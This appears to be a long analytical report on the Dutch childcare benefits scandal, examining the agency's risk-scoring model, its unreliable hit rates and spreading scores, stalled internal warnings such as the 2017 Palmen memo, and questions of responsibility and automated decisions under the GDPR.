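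Ordinary reviews could start a similar loop. A reviewer could mark a parent for special treatment, which sent every later application or change to manual review. The guidelines had no conclusive criteria for when to do this. Reviewers marked 91 of the 100 parents in the 2024 study whose childcare allowance they had stopped. Officials later asked only seven of the 91 for new evidence, so this loop seems to have been weak.

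These findings show that the loops existed, but not how much they changed the model's selections. The ministry's letters to parliament describe a model that adapted constantly, but according to the data protection assessment, staff did not recalculate it very often. New examples could also correct a bias, as they did when the effect of the citizenship indicator weakened. Still, Benefits lost confidence in the old examples. When it began developing a successor in 2020, it concluded that it should not reuse them.

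### A hit rate with nothing to compare it with

To judge whether 66 percent was a good result, Benefits needed to know how often officials would have corrected applications that the model had not selected. A rate of 10 percent would have meant that the model was very good at finding errors, while a rate of 50 percent would have meant that most of its apparent success came from officials reviewing applications strictly.

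Benefits had officials review some randomly selected applications over the years, as the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in November 2021. But *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* lists random samples and control groups among the ways to improve work with such models, which implies that Benefits had not used them systematically.

Benefits came closest to finding the errors through Green Lane, a 2015 plan to approve applications with low scores without further checks. The plan had to meet a legal standard of 95 percent certainty that no more than 1 to 1.5 percent of applications contained errors, so officials began to check samples of the low-risk group. They gave up in 2016 because the sampling took too much work.

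Even if the Green Lane pilot had been completed, it would not have provided a fair comparison between low-risk and high-risk applications. Officials checked the low-risk applications against data they already had, without asking parents for documents. A parent could therefore fail because of a missing document only if they had a high score. The pilot could have shown that low-scoring applications were safe to approve under the lighter check, but not that they would have passed the heavier one.

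If officials had judged a random sample under the all-or-nothing approach, the number of "incorrect" applications alone would have looked like proof that fraud was widespread. Only someone who checked what the errors were would have seen how many ordinary parents the rule could ruin.

The records also left out many of the reviews that found nothing. PwC counted 76,222 investigations by adding up the letters to applicants and the corrections made without a letter. This count excluded any review in which an official sent no letter and changed nothing. Dividing the 61,591 downward corrections by the 76,222 investigations gives a hit rate of 81 percent, which is too high because of the missing reviews.

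The result is close to the 80 percent of clients in CAF cases that staff assumed, without any data, to be "bad", but it cannot justify that assumption. It comes from individual applications that the model had ranked as the riskiest, across two benefits, and includes every kind of correction, whereas the 80/20 approach concerned all the clients of a suspected provider. Checking those clients could not test the ratio properly either. If officials demand complete evidence from every family and treat any gap as disqualifying, they may find most of a group "bad" whatever the provider has done. Even if the ratio had been right, stopping the allowances of the roughly 300 families in CAF 11 would have taken them from about 60 families that had done nothing wrong.

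Reviewers' expectations may have raised the hit rate further. Reviewers could not see an application's score, but PwC learned from interviews that they knew it was high. Several employees said that reviewers might therefore have searched the documents more carefully for the risk, to confirm the score. The 2024 study found no harsher treatment of the model's selections, but its comparison group for childcare consisted of applications that Benefits had also labelled high-risk. If the label itself made reviewers suspicious, both groups would have been treated more harshly.

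Data analysts and reviewers had some contact. Reviewers took part in the brainstorming sessions that produced the indicators, and a team checked a sample of the model's output by hand before a final run. This contact mainly helped to build and adjust the model. Reviewers were not given the reasons for a selection, so a reviewer who kept finding nothing wrong with, say, parents who lived far from their childcare could not know that distance had raised their scores. The ministry's 2022 analysis recommends that the two groups exchange information regularly and that every evaluation include signals from citizens.

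### What managers and ministers could see

Benefits evaluated the model while it was in use. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's November 2021 letter, the evaluations covered how the model worked technically, how officials handled the selected files and what the work yielded. Nobody reflected enough on the model's purpose or on its output as a whole. Staff started to do this in 2018 but did not follow through until the Donner committee's request in late 2019.

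The wording of internal documents shows the same emphasis. Belastingdienst's *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (2017), which the management of Benefits commissioned, has an annex on the "yield" of the supervision teams. Management also had to recoup the cost of extra checks by reducing incorrect payments. For that purpose, a correction counted as a gain whether or not it was justified.

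Ministers received similar figures. The House of Representatives reports that state secretary Eric Wiebes was given statistics on CAF's results in 2015 and 2016, but no account of its methods or the far-reaching consequences for parents. A large number of stopped allowances could mean that CAF had uncovered a lot of fraud or harmed many families, and he could not tell which from the statistics alone.

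Objections were one possible check on these results, but the totals were misleading. The roughly 93,000 selections led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. A manager could easily have taken the objection rate of about 4 percent as a sign that most people accepted the outcome, but the 2024 study suggests otherwise. In its 600 childcare files, 67 applicants had objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them had succeeded at least in part. Among the 100 parents whose allowance officials had stopped, 30 had challenged the decision and 21 had won.

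These proportions hold only for the sample, and people with strong cases may have been more likely to object. But a success rate of about two in three should have prompted someone to check the unchallenged decisions. If a review had produced an example labelled "incorrect" and the parent later won, the label would have stayed wrong unless staff corrected it.

The result of a review could also change when nobody objected. In the same 600 files, other procedures later raised the allowance in 113 cases and lowered it in 120. Some of these changes may reflect only a new income or a different number of childcare hours, but they still show that it was unsafe to treat the result of one review as the truth about an application.

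### How the scores spread

Benefits designed the risk scores to rank applications for one monthly check, and a score meant little outside that ranking. Staff still used the scores for other purposes, often without recording it.

The screening team that assessed signals of organised misuse used the risk scores most. PwC examined 79 of the team's case summaries from 2016 to 2019 and found that 41, covering more than 9,000 people, drew on the scores. In three of these, the scores contributed to the decision to investigate. PwC found that this wider use did not "directly" lead to stopped allowances, but this finding excludes cases in which a score led to an investigation and the investigation led to a stop. In one CAF case, the scores were among the stated reasons for investigating 41 people, 15 of whom later lost at least one benefit, though the outcome might have been the same without the scores.

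Benefits also used the scores in joint projects with municipalities and other agencies to look for fraud at particular addresses. In ten projects, it put forward 107 addresses at least partly because of a high score, and for 56 of them the score was the only reason. It did not share the score with its partners. It gave the reason as "risk childcare allowance" or "risk housing benefit", which did not reveal that the suspicion might rest only on a statistical ranking. Changes to benefits followed at 11 of the 107 addresses, but the hit rate cannot be calculated because Benefits no longer knew which addresses its partners had investigated.

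Benefits once consulted the scores for an inquiry connected with terrorist financing. It also experimented with scores for childcare providers, based partly on the scores of the parents who used them. A provider could therefore look risky because many of its clients were poor single parents. Three case summaries used these provider scores, but PwC found no sign that the scores had led to CAF cases.

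The data team also usually supplied scores to colleagues within Benefits who asked for them, but nobody kept a list of these requests. The team refused requests from outside. PwC interviewed 56 employees and collected more than 2,300 documents, but it did not search individual mailboxes and could not establish how widely the scores had circulated. Because Benefits itself did not know where the information had gone, people whose scores staff had passed on could hardly challenge a suspicion.

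Staff could also misread information from another office. Enbergs and colleagues describe a checkbox called "1x1", which officials ticked to indicate that a case needed further assessment. Staff at the debt collection centre thought it marked a verified fraud case, in which the parent had no right to a personal payment plan. Parents could therefore be refused a plan when their cases only needed further assessment.

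After the monthly selections ended in November 2019, Benefits kept consulting the scores from the last run until mid-July 2020, partly to select addresses for the joint projects. By then the scores were more than seven months old, and a parent's income, household or childcare might have changed.

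## Where internal warnings stopped

Some officials saw that Benefits was treating parents wrongly while its figures looked good. They put their concerns in writing several times from 2012 onwards. The table shows how far six of these warnings got, and includes one review from 2019 that did reach a state secretary.

| Warning | Who raised it | How far it got | Where and why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
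| Advice on De Appelbloesem, 2012 | Officials | Advice on a single case | Full recovery continued, because Benefits saw the parents as fraudsters |
| Memo of August 2013 | Officials at Social Affairs | The ministry that owned the childcare rules | The strict rule stayed, in a year of strong political pressure on fraud |
| Proposal for proportionate recovery, late 2014 | Officials | A proposal | Benefits kept the all-or-nothing approach, which the highest court supported |
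| Plan to put the 80/20 dilemma to politicians, 2015 | Officials | An action point | The state secretary received CAF's results but no account of its methods |
| Palmen memo, March 2017 | The legal adviser at Benefits | The management team of Benefits | The director waited for the National Ombudsman, and nobody filed the memo |
| Notes on the malice or gross negligence label, 2018–2019 | Officials | Internal notes | Officials went on using the label while attention centred on CAF 11 |
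| Review of the CAF 11 file, May 2019 | A new team leader at Benefits | The state secretary, on 4 June 2019 | It got through |

No other warning has been reconstructed as closely as the Palmen memo, so the reasons in the table for the years before 2017 are partly inferred from later events.

The proposal of late 2014 would have removed the main cause of the large debts, but Benefits kept the all-or-nothing approach for almost five more years.

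The 2015 action point concerned whether it was acceptable for Benefits to stop the allowances of all of a provider's clients if a fifth of them had done nothing wrong. Officials could not properly settle this among themselves and evidently recognised it as a political choice, but the question apparently never reached state secretary Eric Wiebes. Benefits changed the practice in mid-2016, which protected new families but did not help those who had lost their allowance in 2014.

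### The memo of March 2017

PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021) is the best evidence on how a warning could get stuck. The ministry commissioned it after the prime minister promised parliament an independent investigation. PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers and obtained digital data from 53.

Sandra Palmen came to Benefits in September 2016 from the older, tax-collecting part of the tax authority. She was the first person at Benefits to coordinate legal and technical quality. The teams that handled applications had almost no such specialists, and most jobs at Benefits required only a basic vocational qualification.

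Palmen's position was weak from the start. At first she worked between the management team and its four divisions, with one member of the team as her contact. Around the turn of the year the managers decided to place her inside a division, where she would no longer report directly to one of them. She disagreed, which was one reason she left in May 2017. The decision came before her memo, so it cannot have been a punishment for writing it.

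In December 2016 a manager asked her to look into CAF 11 because the National Ombudsman had begun to investigate the case. On 8 March 2017, Benefits lost an appeal at the Council of State against one of the CAF 11 parents. A lower court had awarded this parent €7,112 for January to August 2014. The Council had until then upheld the all-or-nothing approach, but it made an exception because Benefits had stopped the payments carelessly and against the rules on suspension. The months before and after the stop therefore had to be assessed separately.

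Palmen wrote her memo two days later. She still thought the case against the childminding agency was strong, but said Benefits had undermined it by using the wrong legal ground to stop the allowances and by violating several principles of law. She asked how staff could have started an investigation without work instructions, how they could have stopped the allowances of 300 people in this way, and why objections had lain untouched for two years. She judged that Benefits had acted reprehensibly (*laakbaar*).

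Palmen advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaint and offer compensation in a settlement that required the parents to give up further objections and appeals. She also wanted the managers to reconsider how Benefits worked. She predicted that the Ombudsman would be very critical and that they would have to accept his recommendations, because otherwise the matter would escalate to the state secretary. She was trying to get them to act, but she argued as if they would want to avoid the state secretary's involvement.

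On 13 March Palmen sent the memo to her contact on the management team, who forwarded it to a colleague. The colleague was alarmed, predicted "an exceptionally big issue" and wanted to inform the director quickly, but also suggested changing one sentence. Palmen had written that she had had no part in the decision to appeal and would have advised against it. The version that went to the director kept her main criticism but replaced her own disagreement with her managers with a remark that Benefits could or should have made a different choice.

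### A working group instead of compensation

The managers discussed the memo the next day, 14 March, at an away day without a fixed agenda. The director and three other members of the team said the discussion was brief and also covered the court ruling and the Ombudsman's investigation. The minutes mention the lost appeal but not the memo. Nobody sent the memo to the team's secretary, who would normally have filed it. It also had no date, addressee, sender or signature, so anyone who found it later would have had trouble identifying it.

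The director told PwC that the memo was not much of a shock, because the outlines of the case were already clear from the Ombudsman's questions. The director did not take the memo to the director-general, the tax authority's highest official, and preferred to wait for the Ombudsman's findings, which came five months later.

The managers did decide to improve how Benefits handled CAF cases, which led to a memo and three process charts fifteen months later, in June 2018. They also decided to form a working group to find a solution with the lawyer who represented some of the parents.

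The working group rejected the settlement that Palmen had proposed. Its members thought parents could get more by proving their full entitlement, and they did not want parents to lose the right to appeal. Benefits therefore offered to recalculate the allowance for every period for which parents could prove entitlement. The lawyer did not want to submit evidence again, because Benefits had left documents unprocessed, responded late and disputed what counted as proof. She asked for a single settlement for all her clients, with compensation for the damage. Benefits replied that the law did not allow that. She suspended the talks in June 2017, and a second attempt failed in September.

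The worry about a bad settlement was reasonable. But Benefits had stopped these allowances as a group, and it would now correct the result only family by family. It also made the correction depend on the kind of paperwork it had mishandled before. By late March its managers had noted that the agency had certainly acted incorrectly in some cases and that the files contained many instances of carelessness, but they still demanded new evidence.

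Those involved in 2017 believe they acted on the memo. The national legal coordinator, who started in that new post at Benefits in November 2018, later told a colleague that the managers had rejected it. Both accounts are partly true, because the managers took up the problem the memo raised but did not adopt the remedy it proposed.

The manager in charge of the working group was also responsible for enforcement and coordinated the answers to the Ombudsman. According to a colleague, this manager hardly reported back to the rest of the team. The group kept no minutes, and the manager refused to speak to PwC. The lack of the manager's account is the largest gap in the reconstruction, because nobody else was as well placed to explain why the talks went as they did.

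### How the memo resurfaced in June 2019

In February 2019 Benefits appointed a team leader with experience of tax audits. While preparing for a debate in parliament, the team leader asked for the audit file on CAF 11 and discovered that there was none, only more than 1,000 loose documents, many of them duplicates. They showed that Benefits had decided to stop the allowances before investigators visited the childminding agency a second time. The investigators had not shared their findings from the agency with the staff who assessed the parents, and the report on the May 2014 investigation was dated 4 May 2016.

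Some of the apparent evidence of fraud was also weak. For instance, childminders' timesheets included hours for dates that did not exist, but nobody had checked whether parents had claimed any allowance for those hours. The team leader went further than Palmen had in her memo, doubting that the investigation justified any of the measures against the parents. Palmen had accepted that the case against the agency was strong.

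The team leader asked the head of Benefits to take these concerns to the director-general, who ordered a full reconstruction of the file. On the morning of 4 June, the director-general and the team leader told state secretary Menno Snel what the reconstruction showed. As recently as March, Snel had assured parliament that the suspicions in the case were serious. After the briefing, he had a crisis manager appointed and the letter to parliament rewritten, and he met some of the parents within a week.

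The review reached Snel partly because of its timing. In April the Council of State had ruled for a CAF 11 parent who was €115.44 short on childcare costs of almost €12,000, and members of parliament were asking questions about the case. The review also had the support of each manager on the way up, which Palmen's memo had lacked.

During the discussions that morning, Snel asked whether anyone had expressed doubts before. The national legal coordinator left the room and telephoned Palmen, who emailed her memo at 12:20. Managers had had the memo in their mailboxes for more than two years.

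The answer then got lost again. Officials were drawing up factsheets for Snel, and the sixth was a timeline of what people had known about CAF 11. Its passage on the memo changed repeatedly:

- 4 June, 13:50: A specialist had sent the management team a memo in March 2017, proposing a different way of handling the files.
- 4 June, 19:57: The draft now quoted Palmen's criticism. It added that the memo had probably not reached the management team, but that officials were still checking this.
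- 4 June, 21:38: The memo had not circulated any further within the agency, and the management team had taken no decision on it.
- 5 June, 13:42: The memo had not been on the team's agenda, and the team had not discussed it.
- 7 June: A different factsheet had taken the place of the timeline, and the reference to the memo had disappeared.

Within a day, a provisional guess had become a firm but incorrect statement. Officials had searched the management team's archive, but nobody had filed the memo there. The 2017 team members whom PwC interviewed said nobody had asked them about this factsheet, and nobody had asked Palmen to contribute to it either. An action list included finding out with whom she had discussed the memo. On 8 June this task was listed as completed, but it remains unclear who completed it or what the answer was.

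One official also told colleagues on 5 June 2019 not to spread the memo further or store it in the ministry's document system. The official later explained that this was meant to protect the search, since filing the memo then would have made it harder to tell whether the ministry had received it in 2017. Another official, reading the emails in January 2021, concluded that colleagues had deliberately kept the memo out of the archives.

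The innocent explanation is plausible, because on 11 June officials archived a draft of the factsheet that referred to the memo, and someone trying to hide the memo would probably have removed that reference. But because of the instruction, the memo itself was still missing from the system that officials would search for later inquiries.

There was also a plan to invite "counter-thinkers" from Benefits, including Palmen, who had written the memo, to give a fuller picture of the period. The deadline was 19 June 2019. Palmen told PwC that nobody contacted her about the plan.

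### How parliament's requests missed it

Several searches and requests between 2018 and 2020 could have brought the memo to light.

In autumn 2018, internal auditors looked for CAF 11 documents on a shared drive with about three million files. They searched only the names of files and folders. The memo was on Palmen's personal drive, in a few mailboxes and in one employee's paper file.

In July 2019 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws used the freedom of information law to request all memos to the state secretary about CAF. An official who knew of the Palmen memo concluded that it fell outside the request because Palmen had written it for the managers of Benefits. The ministry released a note that mentioned the draft factsheets but did not release the factsheets.

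The government's audit service received the memo on 9 March 2020, three days before publishing its report on the CAF cases, and left it out. The auditors had already concluded that top officials knew of the problems by February 2014, so a warning from 2017 did not change that finding.

In August 2020 Palmen sent the memo to the official who was collecting documents for the first parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry committee had asked for documents that had gone to the deputy director-general or higher, because it was investigating ministers and top officials. The memo had not reached that level, so the ministry withheld it, along with thirty other documents that employees had volunteered. As a result, the committee lacked the evidence it needed to understand what had failed to reach ministers and top officials.

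The official who applied the criterion called this a dilemma in an email and pointed out that the committee might later ask why it had not received documents that would have helped it understand the case. A director at the ministry replied that the ministry should supply only what the committee had demanded, and the secretary-general, the ministry's highest official, agreed.

The memo came to light because the draft factsheet from June 2019 mentioned it. Members of parliament found the reference and asked for the memo in October 2020. The House received a redacted version on 20 October, and the inquiry committee received a fuller one on 28 October. The House received an almost complete version only on 4 December, after the public hearings had ended. The ministry had removed what it regarded as officials' personal policy views, a ground for secrecy that the cabinet abandoned in January 2021.

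### What senior officials remembered

PwC found no sign that Snel, finance minister Wopke Hoekstra, or the director-general or secretary-general of the time had received the memo before mid-October 2020. However, on the morning of 5 June 2019, an official emailed the draft factsheet, which referred to the memo, to a large group that included the director-general and the secretary-general.

The secretary-general, the director-general and Snel could all have known in June 2019, from a factsheet, that an adviser had called the agency's conduct reprehensible in 2017. Only the director-general remembered any discussion of the factsheet, and recalled that officials had discussed only its main points. The secretary-general told PwC that he or she did not remember reading it and had not attended the meeting about it. Snel thought he had very probably not read the drafts, given how many documents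 he received each day.

Accounts of 2017 are also hard to reconcile. The director-general said CAF 11 did not come up in conversations with the director of Benefits that March. The director remembered discussing CAF 11 and the Ombudsman's investigation in their fortnightly meetings, but not the memo. Both could be right if the discussions the director remembered took place later in the year.

Lower-ranking staff also forgot about the memo. One manager exchanged emails about it in November 2019 and later could not remember it. A team leader who had received the memo in March 2017 could not recall seeing it before it became public. These lapses make the senior officials' claims more believable but do not confirm them.

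The digital evidence also has gaps. Snel refused access to his private phone, which he said contained no work correspondence. PwC (2021) adds in its appendices that the ministry had wiped the former secretary-general's iPad under its normal procedure, and that no backup remained of the personal drives of Snel and the director-general. The memo's absence from the searched mailboxes is good evidence that nobody emailed it to them, but weaker evidence about what people told one another.

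### Why the warnings went no further

Officials kept treating a general problem as a single case or as a matter of fraud. Benefits suspected the De Appelbloesem parents of fraud, so a large debt looked like a deserved penalty. When Palmen wrote about the legal treatment of 300 families, her managers responded by going through individual appeals. Even in June 2019, when officials considered easing debt collection, they asked whether to do so for all 302 parents in CAF 11 or only for those who needed it. The notes about the malice or gross negligence label concerned a far larger group, and solving CAF 11 would do little for them.

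Summaries also left out the most serious information. Minutes from March 2017 record that Benefits had lost an appeal and that a lawyer had called, but not that its legal adviser had condemned the agency's conduct. Wiebes's statistics on CAF omitted its effect on parents. By the time such information reached a minister, it could look like an ordinary report on the agency's work.

Palmen, the adviser, also lacked independence. She reported to the managers whose decisions she criticised, and Benefits had no senior legal officer to whom she could appeal instead. The managers could change a sentence in her advice and choose another course without having to explain this to anyone outside the agency. Benefits did not appoint a national legal coordinator until November 2018, eighteen months after she had left.

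The agency also lost knowledge of the case when she left and the managers moved. On the evening of 4 June 2019, the secretary-general learned that a former manager at Benefits had destroyed a personal file on CAF 11 while clearing out files to comply with privacy law, and warned that this could look like a cover-up. A preliminary investigation found no indication of deliberate destruction, and the director-general ended the investigation. Whatever the motive, an agency will lose its account of a disputed case when people leave if it keeps that account in personal files.

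Ministers said that a "layer of loam" (*leemlaag*), a dense soil that lets little water through, kept such information from them. The Palmen memo, which stayed inside Benefits for more than two years, fits that description. An internal evaluation that Snel requested in 2019 also partly supports it. Its main points were that Benefits had "reasoned away" the 2017 court ruling and the Ombudsman's investigation, and that the tax authority distrusted supervision by the rest of the ministry.

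At most of the points where warnings stopped, someone had made a decision, so the comparison to loam, a natural obstacle, is imperfect. The director decided to wait, and ministry officials decided to read each request narrowly. If the government's auditors were right that top officials knew of the problems in February 2014, the obstacle was not only at the lower levels. Ministers could also have asked more. Snel's question quickly produced the memo, which suggests that an earlier question might have done the same.

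In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that employees often keep quiet about problems because they think speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They attributed this to managers who fear criticism and to a lack of formal channels for passing it upwards. Benefits clearly lacked such channels. Palmen asked a colleague to handle the memo with care because it was confidential, and her warning about escalation suggests that she knew what her managers feared. Yet she and the other officials in the table did speak up. The people who heard them then kept quiet, which the theory explains less well.

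Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), fits better. She used the term "structural secrecy" for how specialisation, hierarchy and rules about information prevent people from understanding what is happening, even if nobody is hiding anything. In CAF 11, one group investigated the childminding agency, another decided to stop the allowances, and others assessed the parents or defended the decisions in court. None of them needed to see the whole case to do their work. Similarly, each official handling the requests for documents could apply the criteria correctly and still help to keep the memo out of sight.

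Vaughan's explanation can make the outcome seem more inevitable than it was. The managers who read the memo on 13 and 14 March 2017 saw the ruling, the criticism and a proposed remedy. The organisation's structure explains why others did not know about these, but not why these managers chose as they did.

### Whether ministers already knew enough

A less forgiving reading is that the missing memo hardly mattered, because ministers had the essential information and chose not to act on it. Officials made part of this argument themselves when they told PwC that the memo played no important role in June 2019 because its contents were already known from the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report of August 2017.

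The evidence for this reading is strong for the period after that report. In November 2017 the director-general, replying to the Ombudsman on Snel's behalf, acknowledged that parents had got into financial trouble, that Benefits had answered their objections too late, and that the balance had tipped too far towards fighting abuse. In October 2018 Snel told parliament that well-meaning parents had lost allowances they later turned out to be entitled to. It was therefore clear even without the Palmen memo that these families had suffered and were still waiting for a solution.

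Ministers may not have known that the suspicion itself lacked a sound basis. The 2017 letter also contained the reassuring statement that about half of the parents still had no right to the allowance after a new assessment. Like the agency's other statistics, this did not show that those parents had cheated. Snel made a similar argument in parliament in March 2019, stressing that not all of the parents would turn out to be right. He quickly changed course in June after hearing that the investigation was unsound, which suggests that he had believed what officials told him about the fraud.

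It is also possible that he changed course because the court ruling and pressure from parliament had made the old position impossible to defend. The two motives are hard to separate because the review and the pressure came within weeks of each other. On balance, ministers had enough information by late 2017 to demand the underlying evidence and to compensate parents whom Benefits had treated unlawfully. The documents about the Palmen memo are not enough to establish that ministers knowingly left innocent people to suffer.

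### A later memo that did not reach Palmen

Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for benefits and for repairing the damage of the scandal. In September 2025, staff at Dienst Toeslagen, the successor to Benefits, wrote a memo about parents who wanted to know whether they had once received the malice or gross negligence label. Because of an internal working agreement, the agency did not routinely give these parents the documents behind the label. They warned that withholding the documents conflicted with the duty to provide information under general administrative law and would not survive an appeal.

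Palmen said she had not known about this memo. Her ministry confirmed that it had "never reached" her, according to de Kruif in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*. A spokesperson added that officials had taken the memo into account in internal discussions and had established that the practice complied with the legal guidelines. Lawyers for the parents disputed that the agency was being open and said it still withheld underlying documents even when parents explicitly asked for them.

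Officials had again settled a warning about unlawful treatment of parents below the level of the state secretary, who answered to parliament for it. This time, the state secretary had earlier written such a warning herself. That does not necessarily mean someone suppressed the warning, since officials may disagree about the law and a state secretary cannot read every internal memo.

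## Who was responsible for the outcome

When the first parliamentary inquiry questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020, several said the power to end the all-or-nothing approach had belonged to someone else. This was often partly true, because the government had divided the work so that nobody controlled the whole process.

| Participant | What they controlled | Whom or what they could point to |
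|---|---|---|
| Social Affairs | The conditions for the allowance and its budget | Benefits, which had chosen the strict reading of the law |
| Managers at Benefits | How staff applied the law and checked parents | Social Affairs, which owned the rules, and the Council of State, which had approved the strict reading |
| Data analysts | The model's indicators and training examples | Reviewers, who decided on entitlement |
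| Reviewers | Which documents to demand and whether to accept them | The strict rule and the model's selection |
| Debt collectors | Payment plans and seizures | Reviewers, whose decisions created the debt, and from 2017 the fraud team, which judged whether a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence |

### A change of law that neither minister proposed

Frans Weekers, state secretary at Finance until January 2014, first wanted the De Appelbloesem parents to repay only the contribution they had failed to pay, and he agreed to a proposal for this on 17 December 2012. Two days later the Council of State upheld full recovery in one of these cases, and in February his officials advised him to reclaim everything. He told the inquiry that he had not felt able to depart from the highest court's reading of the law, and that full payment of the contribution was also Social Affairs' policy.

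Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of Social Affairs from 2012 to 2017, received a memo about the same ruling that month. His officials mentioned that parents faced large repayments, but they asked him to decide a separate issue, whether to close a loophole that let childminders return a parent's contribution as a gift. He left the law as it was. "I should have questioned more thoroughly," he told the inquiry. In May 2013 the tax authority's director-general warned his counterpart at Social Affairs that parents would be very unhappy. The counterpart insisted on going ahead with the repayments, which began in June.

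A second attempt came closer. The House of Representatives reconstructed it from documents and testimony:

- September 2014: After staff had raised concerns, the managers of Benefits decided that they could award part of the allowance in relevant cases.
- November 2014: State secretary Eric Wiebes wrote in the margin of a memo that he wondered why parents had to repay the whole amount.
- December 2014: Finance proposed to Social Affairs that, except in cases of fraud, the allowance should depend on the costs a parent had actually paid. Wiebes agreed to telephone Asscher if Social Affairs wanted to keep the existing rule. Asscher's officials told him about the tax authority's concerns but did not give him the proposal.
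- January 2015: The childcare director at Social Affairs told Finance that the ministry would not propose a change.
- February 2015: The tax authority's director-general learned of the refusal. Nobody told Wiebes, so he never made the call.
- July 2015: Officials informed Asscher that milder recovery was no longer a priority for Wiebes. Nobody could later explain why they thought so.
- January 2016: Wiebes wrote on another document that he still considered it reasonable to reclaim only the contribution. He then met the officials handling a similar case, who spoke so harshly about the parents that he came away believing they were thoroughly malicious.

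Neither minister rejected the change. Asscher could say he had not received a proposal, and Wiebes could say he was waiting for a signal to call. But both had read about the size of the repayments, and a single question from either would have revealed that their officials disagreed. In September 2014, a member of parliament had asked Asscher about parents in debt, and he had answered that the state secretary at Finance was working on solutions.

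It is also doubtful that Benefits originally needed a new law, since the State Advocate had thought in 2009 that existing law left room for partial awards. Benefits asked the courts to confirm its strict reading of the law, then treated the rulings as a reason why only Social Affairs could help. After the rulings, the law was a serious obstacle, but Benefits had helped to make it one.

Social Affairs could have proposed a milder rule, but it had a financial interest in corrections and was closer to the enforcement than its formal role suggests. In May 2013 its director-general urged the tax authority to spend extra money on checking benefits. The resulting plan gave Benefits €25 million a year, of which €16.5 million was to come from Social Affairs' childcare budget. The then director of Benefits testified that the ministries wanted that money returned. In late 2018 Benefits moved staff from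 objections to checks to meet the savings target that came with this money, and its new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

### Many hands, and the reviewer among them

The political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed cases like this one in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions had contributed to the outcome, and whether that person had acted in ignorance or under compulsion, though ignorance does not excuse someone who ought to have known. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that can punish people for things they could not control, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets individuals escape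 responsibility.

By this standard, some participants were more responsible than others. The managers who chose the strict reading in 2009 knew they could have chosen a milder one. The officials at Social Affairs who turned down the 2014 proposal knew why Finance wanted it. Asscher and Wiebes knew less, but they knew enough to ask questions. The analysts did not make the rule that turned small errors into large debts, but they could have checked much earlier whom the model was selecting.

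The reviewers are the hardest to judge. They contributed directly to the harm and could see how much money each parent had to repay. But they received files already marked as high-risk, without reasons, and the strict rule left them little to decide. They could still, for example, telephone a parent about a missing document, so they were responsible for careless reviews, but hardly for the rule itself.

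In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that after accidents involving automated systems, the blame often falls on a nearby human who had little control. In her view, this protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the pilots.

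The reviewers had limited control, as this idea describes, and so did the staff who stopped allowances in CAF cases. The law required these staff to suspend the advance, but Benefits' decision software had no option for this, so they stopped the allowance instead. The part about blame fits less well, because newspapers and politicians mostly blamed ministers, the tax authority or the algorithm, and no reviewer became the public face of the scandal.

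Parents came closer than the reviewers to being a moral crumple zone. They had to answer for contracts and timesheets that a childminding agency had often drawn up, in a process they controlled even less than the reviewers did. Elish was writing about operators, not the people a system judges, so applying her concept to parents stretches it. The reviewers' presence did protect the system in another way, by letting the government argue that a human had made every decision.

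### Whether the model made decisions

In a December 2021 letter, state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen told parliament that the model made no automated decisions about the right to an allowance. In the same letter, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) conceded that people whom the model ranked as most likely to have made an error ran a greater risk of a large correction, because reviewers at the time applied a strict rule.

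Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, in principle forbids decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Dutch law makes an exception for some automated decisions by public bodies, but not for those based on profiling, so if Article 22 covered what the model did, Benefits had no exception to rely on.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice gave "decision" a broad meaning in its SCHUFA ruling. The case, discussed by Dommering (2024) in *Annotatie NJ 2024 334*, concerned a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to meet their payment obligations and supplied the scores to others, such as banks. The agency argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise someone who was refused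 a loan might get no explanation, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

This is close to the problem of many hands, but the SCHUFA ruling does not necessarily cover everything that happened to the parents. The GDPR has applied only since 25 May 2018, so it covers at most the model's last eighteen months. Within that period, each consequence of selection has to be assessed separately.

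Withheld payments are the strongest case, because selection delayed a new applicant's money before any human had looked at the file. Benefits could argue that a delay for checking is ordinary administration, and the data protection authority accepts that extra time or a light, regular check does not normally affect someone significantly (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, 2025). But several months without childcare money is a serious matter for a single parent on €15,000 a year.

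The argument is weaker for repayment of the whole allowance. In SCHUFA, the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, but reviewers at Benefits did not lower the payment in about a third of the selected applications. A legal rule limited the reviewers' discretion, and it applied just as strictly to parents whom the model had not selected.

A parent could still argue that the review was too superficial to count as human intervention. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects an official to understand at least roughly how a tool selects cases, to be able to take individual circumstances into account, and to overrule the tool where necessary. The reviews at Benefits did not meet at least the first two criteria. However, these are a regulator's criteria from 2025, and a court might not accept them for a rule that came from the law rather than the software.

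The authority considers that automatically storing or sharing the profiles of people marked as risks, for use in other decisions, will often affect those people significantly. Benefits did use its scores for other purposes, but staff often passed them on by hand, and other officials investigated before anyone's benefits changed.

The defence was therefore right about the final decision on entitlement, but it left out what selection did to families before that decision.

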